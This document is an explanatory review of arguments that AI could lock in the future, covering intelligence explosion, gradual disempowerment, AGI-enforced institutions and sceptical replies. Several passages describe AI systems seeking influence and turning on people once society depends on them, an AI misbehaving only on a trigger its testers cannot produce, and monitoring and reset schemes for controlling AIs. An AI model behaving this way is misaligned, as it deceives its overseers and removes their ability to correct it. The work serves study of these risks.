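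Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. But 16 transcripts contain some scepticism about explosive growth because of technical limits, and academics tended to be more doubtful than people at the leading companies. The sample was not random. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through referrals and professional contacts, so people who took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be included. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how common these opinions are in the field as a whole.

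The interviews offer some support for the move from "fast" to "uncontrolled". In 17 transcripts, participants worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. A professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means", which is close to the assumption behind step 2. But a scientist at a leading company disagreed with the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected gradual change that people could observe.

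The interviews provide much less evidence about permanence. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for participants as a process that eventually "no longer requires human intervention", but such a process can still allow intervention, as an aircraft on autopilot does. None of the 14 main questions was about whether people could regain control once they had lost it. A larger 2023 survey has a similar limitation. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that 53% of its respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely, but the survey defined one only by how much technological progress would speed up.

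One participant, a researcher who had left a leading company, feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise think that a first mover's advantage might last for years or even indefinitely. In that case the AIs would still be obeying people, who could choose to give up the advantage.

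## The view that dependence on AI will become impossible to undo

A society could become unable to do without AI even if nobody made a decision that looked irreversible. Suppose a hospital hands its staff scheduling to an AI system. It could go back to human schedulers next month, as long as its suppliers, its insurer and the agency that sends it nurses still deal with them. A few years later, those organisations have all adopted AI systems too, and their systems exchange thousands of messages a day with the hospital's. Each organisation could have reversed its decision at first, but now none can easily go back unless the others do too.

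People who hold this view think that many sensible choices can add up to a dependence on AI that nobody can undo, even without a sudden loss of control or an AI that seeks power.

### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's language model alignment team, described an early version of this view in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He observes that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can use it to reduce reported crime more easily than to prevent crime. In his scenario, people at first notice when a measure stops matching the real goal, and they correct the measure. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, and AI takes over the corrections too. Christiano doubts that there will be any one point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people "really will be getting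 richer for a while".

The essay also describes a more sudden change, in which some AI systems might come to seek influence. As long as people could remove them, their best strategy would be to make themselves useful. Christiano expects this to change once society depends on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them fail together. That dependence would make it possible for the systems to act against people. He thinks the failure would probably come when a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack had already weakened society.

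In an interview, Filan (2021) asked Christiano why people could not take work back from AI, and Christiano gave two reasons. First, if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have no comparable alternative to give the work to. Second, if 100 billion human-level AI systems share the world with 10 billion people and run most of the armies, they could stop anyone who tried. The second reason applies only if AI systems oppose people, but the first could keep people dependent on AI even if every system were obedient. Later work has mostly developed the first reason.

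### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as through voting and boycotts. A less visible reason, which they think matters more, is that these systems need people in order to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

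Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

They say that losing influence might leave humanity unable to recover, but that people can still intervene now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and never regain a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. The case for irreversibility therefore depends on which mechanisms would prevent humans from regaining influence, and on whether the barriers they create last.

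### Competition and lost skills

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't, because AI makes decisions faster and its owners can copy it cheaply. This competition could start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that unaided workers will first compete with people working with AI assistants, whose output may already depart from human values. States face similar pressure from their rivals, and Christiano expects any that "put on the brakes" to fall behind economically and militarily.

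The barrier here is economic, and it is higher for one company going back alone than for a whole industry going back together. Suppose AI has cut a haulage company's costs by 5%, and the company now has a 4% profit margin. If it alone returned to human planners, it would make a loss. If every haulier had to return, customers would pay about 5% more and no company need fail. The barrier grows as AI's advantage grows, and a law or treaty that bound all competitors would remove much of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose such rules, along with taxes on AI revenue, but regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Companies and countries gain more by evading a rule when it sacrifices more value.

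Competition also discourages people from learning the work. Once a task looks likely to be automated, companies stop training people for it and young people stop choosing it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It means skills can start to disappear before AI can replace them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that investors will ask why they should put money into human skills when machines offer a better return.

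This barrier is technical. It grows for about one working lifetime, as experienced people retire. After that, little expertise is left to lose. Simulators or AI tutors might still help newcomers learn the work.

### Systems that rely on one another

Kulveit and colleagues also draw on a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. These companies form a closed "production web" in which they supply one another and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. A company that brought people back would become a slow and awkward partner for the rest.

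The barrier is again mainly technical, and it can grow much faster than the number of organisations involved. Ten organisations form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Wherever the systems in a pair rely on each other's outputs, engineers have to replace or test the connection before people can take over one side. The barrier can also shrink, because organisations periodically replace their computer systems and could then simplify them or adopt standard connections that a person could also operate. They would need a reason to pay for that, and Christiano warns that a deliberate effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines "might itself be very expensive".

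### Governments that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues see the loss of people's power to decide as the most important barrier to undoing dependence on AI. Rulers have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and people have won schools and votes partly in return. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI companies paid most of the tax, and AI ran the offices and the army, citizens might still hold elections, but the government could ignore the results with little to fear.

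Their main precedent is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from a source such as oil instead of taxing its citizens' work, and tends to be less accountable to them. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use while they still have an incentive to. The paper overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, but those citizens cannot vote their rulers out, which looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute.

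Norway is a harder case for the argument. It was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil income may help rulers withhold power from citizens but not be enough to take it from those who already have it. Governments also court pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, because they vote. Defenders of the view can answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that people still count the pensioners' votes and enforce the result. No state has yet been able to do without its people altogether, so these precedents can't show how such a state would act.

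If this barrier forms, it probably reinforces itself, because people who have lost some leverage are less able to resist losing more. Nothing comparable to people retiring or equipment wearing out would remove it.

### Political defence of AI

Companies that earn money from AI have a reason to lobby against limits on it, and the more they earn, the more they can spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why the economy, culture and the state may fail to keep one another in check. They add that a remedy in one of these areas can leave people with less power in another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it protects them from poverty but also gains power over people whose taxes it used to rely on.

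Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI entrepreneurs and everyone whose livelihood depends on the industry's growth. But he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that strengthens the trend. He expects people who lose work or autonomy to organise against it, and notes that many of them will be skilled professionals, better placed to do so than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds. If so, a country that had kept its human-run systems longer could lend staff and knowledge to one that wanted to return to them.

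This political barrier could therefore either grow or fade. Kulveit and colleagues give the tobacco industry as an example of a business using its money to shape policy and public opinion. The industry delayed controls for decades, yet many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places. Those governments still depended on voters and workers, however. If people lose that leverage first, a similar effort to restrict AI might come too late.

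### An electricity operator hands over dispatch

A hypothetical example shows how these barriers combine. Dispatch means deciding, minute by minute, which power stations run and at what output, so that supply matches demand. Grid operators already use software to calculate a cheap and safe schedule, while control-room engineers supervise it and handle emergencies. Suppose an operator with 90 such engineers, spread evenly over 30-year careers, hands dispatch entirely to AI and stops hiring. The AI cuts the operator's $10 billion yearly fuel bill by 2%, or $200 million.

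After one year, 87 of the engineers are still below retirement age and remember the work, and the control room and old software are still there. The operator could run the two systems side by side for a few months and then switch back, though the $200 million a year is the main obstacle.

After ten years, 60 of the engineers are still below retirement age, but many have other jobs and are out of practice. Millions of home batteries and electric cars now charge when the AI signals them to, far more than a control room could direct. Neighbouring operators also plan around the AI's forecasts. Going back would mean retraining staff, adapting conventional software to the new grid and keeping more power stations in reserve in case of mistakes. That might take five years and would raise bills. A government could order it, but the operator would struggle to justify the cost to its regulator.

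After AI has run a power grid for thirty years, nobody of working age would have dispatched it without AI. To return the grid to human control, engineers might have to divide it into smaller regions that people could manage, and train crews on simulators or abroad. This could take a decade or two, but it would be possible, since the engineers who ran the first grids had nobody to learn from either. Getting someone to order the change would be harder, because hospitals and factories would oppose years of less reliable power, and the responsible ministry would by then take its advice from AI and much of its revenue from AI companies.

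Switching to a different AI would be easier at every stage, and would be enough if the problem were one faulty product or a greedy supplier. It would not help if all the available systems had the same flaw.

The operator could also keep the option of going back by having a crew run the grid without AI for one day a month from the start. This would cost about $6.6 million a year in lost savings, plus the crew's wages. The operator would also have to keep the grid simple enough for the crew to run, which might cost far more. A regulated monopoly could perhaps pass that cost on to its customers, but a company with rivals might not survive it. The example therefore supports the emphasis Kulveit and colleagues place on competition.

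### Time to respond and wealth to live on

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might help small groups seize power. He argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them.

The electricity operator has plenty of time to act, but for most of it the AI works well and nobody has a reason to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that governments would similarly keep turning to visible emergencies while humans more slowly lost influence. Duvenaud said in an interview with Rob Wiblin that there might be a long period of cheap goods and luxury apartments before land or energy became so scarce that people had to compete with machines for it. He considers good advice from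 AI the best reason for hope. But he points out that people can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and that governments may not let citizens use an AI that would help them organise against the state.

Davidson also doubts that people in general would lose their economic power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. He expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that if people have solved alignment, a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

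In the comments on Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors replies that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose power quietly, since one was beheaded and another overthrown. Parliament restored the monarchy eleven years after executing Charles I, so the first of those losses was not permanent. Duvenaud, who puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small share of the wealth forever.

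If Davidson is right, dependence on AI could be irreversible for most people but still reversible for the few who own the AI. Those owners would be like the ruler who could restore elections but never does.

### The comparison with electricity and computers

Modern societies already depend on technologies they could not easily give up. A large city without electricity would soon run short of clean water, and a bank would struggle to return to paper ledgers. But this dependence has not locked them into particular values. Democracies, monarchies and communist states all run on electricity, and Spain went from dictatorship to democracy in the 1970s without having to rebuild its grid. Anyone who argues that dependence on AI would lock in values needs to explain why AI is different.

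Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, and left the decisions to them. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to decide which sums are worth doing. Printing presses spread ideas that people wrote for other people to read. AI could replace human thought in all these roles, including deciding what to do. On this account, politics stayed open in electrified countries because rulers still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate.

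This is a good reason not to take much comfort from the example of electricity. But it depends on a forecast that AI will replace people almost completely. If a port still needed a tenth of its workers, those workers could close it by striking. Software already makes some decisions, for instance in trading and logistics, and people have so far kept control of the institutions that use it.

The reply also explains how people might lose their say, but not which values would then prevail. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI to speed up cultural change and produce more extreme ideologies. A civilisation might be unable to remove AI and still see its values change greatly from one decade to the next. Duvenaud expects competition to favour whatever grows fastest, and so to push civilisation towards growth for its own sake. If he is right, competition would narrow the range of likely futures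 whether or not anyone could still remove the AI.

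## The view that only lasting control over the future amounts to lock-in

A society that could never remove its AI but kept changing its values would not be locked in by the standards of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, or of MacAskill. Lock-in would usually require a person or institution that wants to keep particular values in place for a very long time and is able to do so.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, the three authors argue that AGI would supply the means. An institution that had AGI could preserve detailed goals without losing any of the detail and carry them out faithfully. If it were also powerful enough at the start, it could stop anyone from interrupting it for at least millions of years. (Lock-in on their definition does not always need a controller. Besides human extinction, it includes a scattering of independent settlers through space that leaves nobody able to coordinate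 them again.)

A world government that wanted to keep a particular constitution for a million years would have to store it, enforce it as the founders meant it, and survive.

### Storing the founders' goals

Writing preserves rules much better than it preserves judgement. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never saw, because they did not record enough of their views. An AGI could preserve far more of the founders' views by spending years with them, going through how each clause should apply in unusual cases. It could then answer questions about such cases long after the founders' deaths. If engineers learn to copy a human brain into a computer, they could store the founders themselves. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of asking the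 Supreme Court.

Computers sometimes corrupt stored data, for instance when stray radiation flips a bit from 0 to 1. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, a reader called Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would need to last a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 errors a day in every 100 billion bits.

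- With one copy, any given bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years unchanged.
- With three copies, reset once a day, a given bit is almost certain to survive, but a whole petabyte would still pick up more than a million errors.
- With five copies, there is about a 99.99% chance that the petabyte survives without a single error.

Protecting the data from earthquakes and careless staff also requires separate sites. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and somebody always replaces the data within a day, then the chance that at least one site is intact at all times over the billion years is about 99.96%. Protecting one petabyte would take 25 petabytes of storage in total.

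These figures assume that errors occur independently and that somebody keeps replacing worn-out hardware. A fault in software that every site used could corrupt all the copies at once. Trammell also wondered whether a civilisation that gave 96% of its storage to backups would fall behind its rivals. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this much protection.

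### Enforcing them with AI

A perfectly stored constitution still needs someone to enforce it. The enforcers have to keep learning about a changing world, which might alter what they want. If the enforcer were an AI that kept its goals in a separate file, an institution could prevent this by protecting the file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the same may be true of AGI.

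The main proposed safeguard is to keep an exact copy of the AI from its first day. When a difficult case comes up, the institution starts the copy, briefs it on the case, and asks for a ruling. Because the briefing can influence the answer, the institution might start several copies, brief them differently, and have them debate the case. AIs doing routine work could return to a well-tested state every so often. For jobs that need years of accumulated experience, the institution could have fresher copies supervise the experienced AI. The supervisors might not understand everything it did, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

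The institution would also test its AIs in simulated crises. An AI no more capable than its testers should have trouble telling a test from the real thing, because the testers would notice any clue it could. But an AI might plan to misbehave only when it sees a signal the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The proposed response is to supervise AIs closely whenever an unprecedented input of this kind appears, and to develop tools that can read an AI's intentions from its internal computations.

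All of this depends on first solving a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. The institution could use very slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any competitor that used less careful ones. Its AIs would also not need to match the founders' values exactly. For example, an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and still stop every serious violation.

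Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AGI at roughly human level and consider superintelligence unimportant to their argument. On their account, a civilisation could lock in its values without recursive self-improvement. It might have reason to forbid self-improvement, since testers can check an AI more reliably when it is no more capable than they are.

### Surviving disasters and opponents

The last part of the argument begins with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. The institution then has to survive any natural event and anything its opponents do.

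The paper cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation for good in any century. Spread evenly, that is one in a million per year, which would give a civilisation only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. For a 90% chance, the institution would have to be about ten times as safe from nature as humanity is, which seems achievable. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops. AIs could run on nuclear power until the dust settled, and disease would not affect them.

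Human opponents could not bring the institution down by refusing to work, since AIs would do every essential job. Opponents would have to attack it, and the institution could watch for that. At the extreme, it would assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and by the paper's estimate those chips probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain. At that price, eight billion AI guards would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But the cost of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the guards would cost about $3 trillion a year after thirty years.

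The institution could probably manage with much less surveillance. It would have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control, where they might build a rival power. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, but only if hearing them could corrupt its AIs. Cybersecurity is the least certain part of the argument, because a highly centralised world might be open to a single devastating hack that a decentralised one would survive. Aliens are also an exception, because they could be just as powerful when the two civilisations met, though on the models cited in the paper a first sighting is probably billions of years away.

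### Why earlier regimes did not last

Many past regimes have sought this kind of stability, but none has come close to it. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians tore down many of the monuments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that regimes failed for reasons AGI could remove.

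| Cause of instability | Example | How AGI or dominance could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of communism in the Soviet Union and China | AIs do not age, and backups survive accidents |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant institution could control new technology until there was nothing important left to invent |
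| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or stand aside and let it happen | Aligned AI soldiers would not change sides |

Foreign influence can unsettle a regime without an invasion. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would end such influence, but the argument assumes that there is one and does not show that there will be. According to the paper, world government has not been technically possible for very long, so its absence so far is weak evidence that nobody will create one.

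The evidence is mixed on how much ending ageing would help a regime last. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so ending ageing would do little to preserve a regime that was still vulnerable to coups and invasions.

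Rebellion seems to deserve the most attention, because AI could affect it before any world government existed. A regime that has automated its army no longer needs soldiers to obey it. Kulveit and colleagues fear this change because it would deprive ordinary citizens of leverage. Heavy dependence on AI could help a ruler achieve lock-in, although the ruler would still need to keep the AI loyal.

### What the authors claim, and how confidently

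Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storage and survival are solid. They are somewhat less sure that AIs would carry out the institution's goals faithfully. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot show that they have ruled out every source of value drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

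They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by giving up economic growth and new technology, which would remove most of the occasions on which values change. Stability for trillions of years is harder, because the institution would have to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, the authors still think a society could probably be this stable, and that their arguments fairly robustly support giving the possibility at least a 20% chance.

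All of these estimates are about feasibility. Even if there is a 20% chance that something is possible, the chance that anyone will do it may be very small. In the discussion of the paper, Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, objected that feasibility is the wrong question. He argued that if the only way to achieve lock-in wasted 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the fact that lock-in was possible.

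The paper gives reasons why people might want lock-in. A very rich society would have the resources to make itself very stable, and states that distrusted each other could jointly build AIs to enforce a compromise. There is also an argument that lock-in becomes more likely over time. A constant yearly chance of reversal eventually ends any regime, and in the same way, a constant yearly chance of entering a condition that nobody ever leaves eventually puts a society in one. This argument works only if such conditions exist.

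MacAskill goes further and argues that far-reaching control over the future is fairly likely to become possible this century, and that somebody is then fairly likely to try to exert it. Recursive self-improvement matters more to his argument because it affects the timing. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his longer paper, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. He expects that it would deliver, in quick succession, many of the technologies for lock-in, and that one country or alliance would probably become far stronger than the rest.

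### Other ways to keep values in place

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly imagine an institution that must guard against change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds ways that people might never come to want change.

One way for a regime to last is for those in power not to die. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. With no rival outside the country, such a regime could last indefinitely. But it might be less stable than it sounds because, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note, people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy might want power for itself. They suggest that designers could modify the copies or use a new kind of AI instead.

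Rulers could also design the next generation. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and whoever builds them will choose their preferences. MacAskill thinks a dictator's subjects would more likely approve of the regime than secretly hate it, because someone would have designed them to approve, and the dictator would then hardly need surveillance. Even in a democracy, parents who could choose their children's values might accidentally end moral progress, if it happens partly because children grow up to disagree with their parents.

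People may also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of his faith, so that no evidence would change his mind. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove their loyalty to a party or their disgust at a forbidden opinion. An edit could also include a wish never to reverse it, which would help it last.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI might similarly let a country make a credible, irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country itself. Such a commitment could be irreversible even for the government that made it, but might have little influence on the very long run if nobody ever attacked.

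Finally, defence might become much easier than attack. Lock-in would then not require a single dominant power, because each power could hold what it already had. MacAskill thinks this is most plausible in space. If nobody can capture a defended star system, the groups that first settle the stars could keep them forever. He estimates that sending small craft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output, so settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways past them, so lock-in of this kind would require defence to keep its advantage until nothing important is left to invent.

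A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or institutions with conflicting values kept competing. Natural selection might then continue among them, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. Robin Hanson, who criticises MacAskill's account in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, has described a settlement of space with much variation and selection. Strong defences would prevent selection by conquest, but one group could still outgrow or out-persuade another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that such competition might not favour any particular values, since AIs might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their ultimate goals. If they are wrong, lasting control probably requires either a single dominant power or an agreement that the major powers can enforce.

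### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution can reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" if its leaders use 10 secure years to gain another 20, then use those to gain another 40, and so on. It therefore doesn't need to be stable for a million years when it is founded.

How well this works depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, *n* periods last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, so 17 periods last about 1.3 million years. The chance of surviving that long is the product of the chances of surviving each period.

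| Chance of losing power in each period | Chance of lasting 150 years (4 periods) | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years (17 periods) | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 66% | 17% | none |
| 1% every time | 96% | 84% | none |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 81% | 70% | none |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 82% | 81% | 81% |

Even in the first row, the chance of survival is much higher than it would be without the doubling, since a 10% risk every decade would make survival for a million years practically impossible. But a regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The risk in the third row shrinks too slowly for that, while the risk in the fourth halves every time, which is fast enough.

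Halving is a demanding assumption because each period is twice as long as the one before, so the risk per year has to fall by three quarters each time. Even then, it would take about 5,000 years for the yearly risk to drop below 1 in 10 million, roughly the level that gives an arrangement a 90% chance of lasting a million years. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, but no evidence about how fast. The risk may also stop falling at some point. If some accident had a one-in-a-million chance of ending the regime every year, whatever its leaders did, the chance of lasting a million years would be at most 37%.

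The fourth regime has a 19% chance of ever falling, and about 18 of those percentage points come from the first 150 years. Anyone who wanted to prevent its lock-in would therefore have by far the best chance during that period, while its hold on power still looked temporary.

Entrenchment can also deepen over time. A group might at first secure only its own position and later start to fix particular laws or values. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, applies the same idea to something he would welcome. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.) The country that leads in AI might pause development for a month, learn that it needs more time, and extend the pause by another month and then by several. A worldwide convention might write a constitution to last one year, then renegotiate it.

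Jacob Watts, a commenter, pointed out that a ruler who wants power today will probably still want it in ten years, whereas a pause continues only if the people in charge keep deciding that more reflection is worthwhile, and they might change their minds. Watts added that a series of conventions, each binding the world for longer than the last, could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

### Value drift

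Wei Dai described a kind of value drift that backups would not prevent. In a hypothetical civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible, one AI comes up with a design that seems to produce pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument for the design is wrong, but all the AIs accept it because it exploits a flaw in reasoning that they share. From then on the civilisation produces something other than pleasure, even though nobody has altered the stored goal. A majority vote would not help, because all the voters make the same mistake.

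Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen. He suggested that a careful civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many reviewers check it, and guessed that one that sincerely wanted the right answer would probably find it. A less open-minded civilisation could confine almost all its AIs to narrow tasks and let none of them do philosophy, though he called this a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could separate narrow tasks from philosophy so neatly, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. A civilisation that banned philosophy might therefore also have to give up much of its technical progress.

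Current AI systems provide some evidence about drift, though on a tiny scale. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run a simulated investment fund for 30 steps. They instructed the agents to maximise profit, but messages during the simulation urged the agents to cut emissions instead. One older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards the emissions goal, while all the newer ones held to profit apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and asked them to continue it for ten more steps. Several carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

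The second result suggests a problem for reset copies. A fresh copy has to learn what has happened since it was made, and if it learns this from the records of an AI that has drifted, it may drift too. Briefing several copies differently would help, as long as the briefings did not all come from the same source. But the agents in this experiment got their goals from written instructions, and an AGI whose goals came from training might be harder to sway.

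In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested something closer to a reset. Their agents improved a program over 15 sessions, and before every session the software restored a short statement of values in the agent's instructions. Agents whose statement favoured bold changes scored higher across six tasks than agents whose statement favoured caution. When the agents could revise their own statements, the differences in performance narrowed. Restoring the values from outside seems to have preserved differences that the agents' own revisions would have eroded. But the researchers compared scores on coding tasks, so the result does not show that the agents' values became more alike.

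### Moral convergence

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that moral reflection might lead every thoughtful institution to much the same values. If so, they say, their claim that institutions could be stabilised around many different values would be false for institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it led, but would still hold for those that refused.

Convergence would therefore prevent lock-in only if it worked even on people who do not want to be persuaded. No argument could persuade MacAskill's zealot, who has edited his mind so that he cannot doubt. Even if thoughtful people would eventually agree, the future could still depend on whether a closed-minded group took control first.

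### Unsolved alignment

The philosopher Michael Plant noticed a tension between this view and the more pessimistic writing on AI. Lock-in by an institution requires that people can align AI and reset it at will, but many who fear AI think people will be unable to do either. Finnveden replied that the two positions are about different things. Even Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He doubts they will learn enough in time without a chance to fail and try again.

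The reply works as a defence of the claim that lock-in is feasible, but it gives less support to the claim that lock-in will happen soon. The easy form of alignment the argument relies on takes time, and only an institution that is already dominant has that time. A government that needed powerful AI to become dominant would have to align it while still racing its rivals. Governments that became dominant by agreement could avoid this if they reached the agreement before anyone built dangerous AI.

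An experiment with simulated people suggests that giving an AI the right values may be harder than keeping them in place. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) assigned about 1,200 AI characters value profiles from a worldwide survey and had them debate topics such as retirement ages and automation in shops. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, while only 2–7% drifted later. Even a 2% drift rate over a short series of conversations would be far too high for an institution that had to last a million years, unless something kept correcting the drift.

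Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people build AGI without solving alignment, the most likely result is that misaligned AIs rule the world. They do not discuss whether those AIs could build stable institutions. To do so, the AIs would have to make sure that their successors shared their goals, which is much the same problem that people had failed to solve.

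## The view that the future stays open after any threshold

Two kinds of sceptic doubt that an AI threshold will settle the future. Some think nobody can hold anything fixed for very long, whatever technology they have. Others think recursive self-improvement continues what engineers already do, and that there is no distinct moment after which everything is different.

### Hanson on equilibrium and competition

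Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the "foom" debate, argued in *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe* (2018) that most attempts to have a large and predictable influence on the distant future fail. Most features of the world are in some physical, biological or social equilibrium, and they tend to return to it after somebody changes them. If, for example, other forces undid 2% of what remained of a change every year, about 13% of it would be left after a century and less than two billionths after a thousand years.

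Hanson allows some exceptions. A push occasionally tips the world into a new equilibrium. People can also influence things that are "plastic now but will become more rigid later", such as the early standards for a new technology. A world government might also last a very long time and keep features its founders gave it. The Crooked Timber post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists "early plasticity, later rigidity" among MacAskill's contentious claims about history. Hanson's examples of this pattern include AM radio and fax machines, whose early designers had unusual influence until people stopped relying on their designs. These examples support the claim for single technologies, but not for a whole civilisation.

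His next post, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, takes competition into account. Species and cultures have always competed to make the future resemble them, and most have lost. Hanson is puzzled that none of them uses saving, an apparently easy method. Investments have long grown faster than the economy. With a return of 5% and growth of 3%, a fund that spent nothing would double its share of the world's wealth about every 36 years, and multiply it a thousandfold in 360. He leans towards the explanation that cultures have not yet found a good general way to make long-term plans, and do not trust groups of people to hold assets for them.

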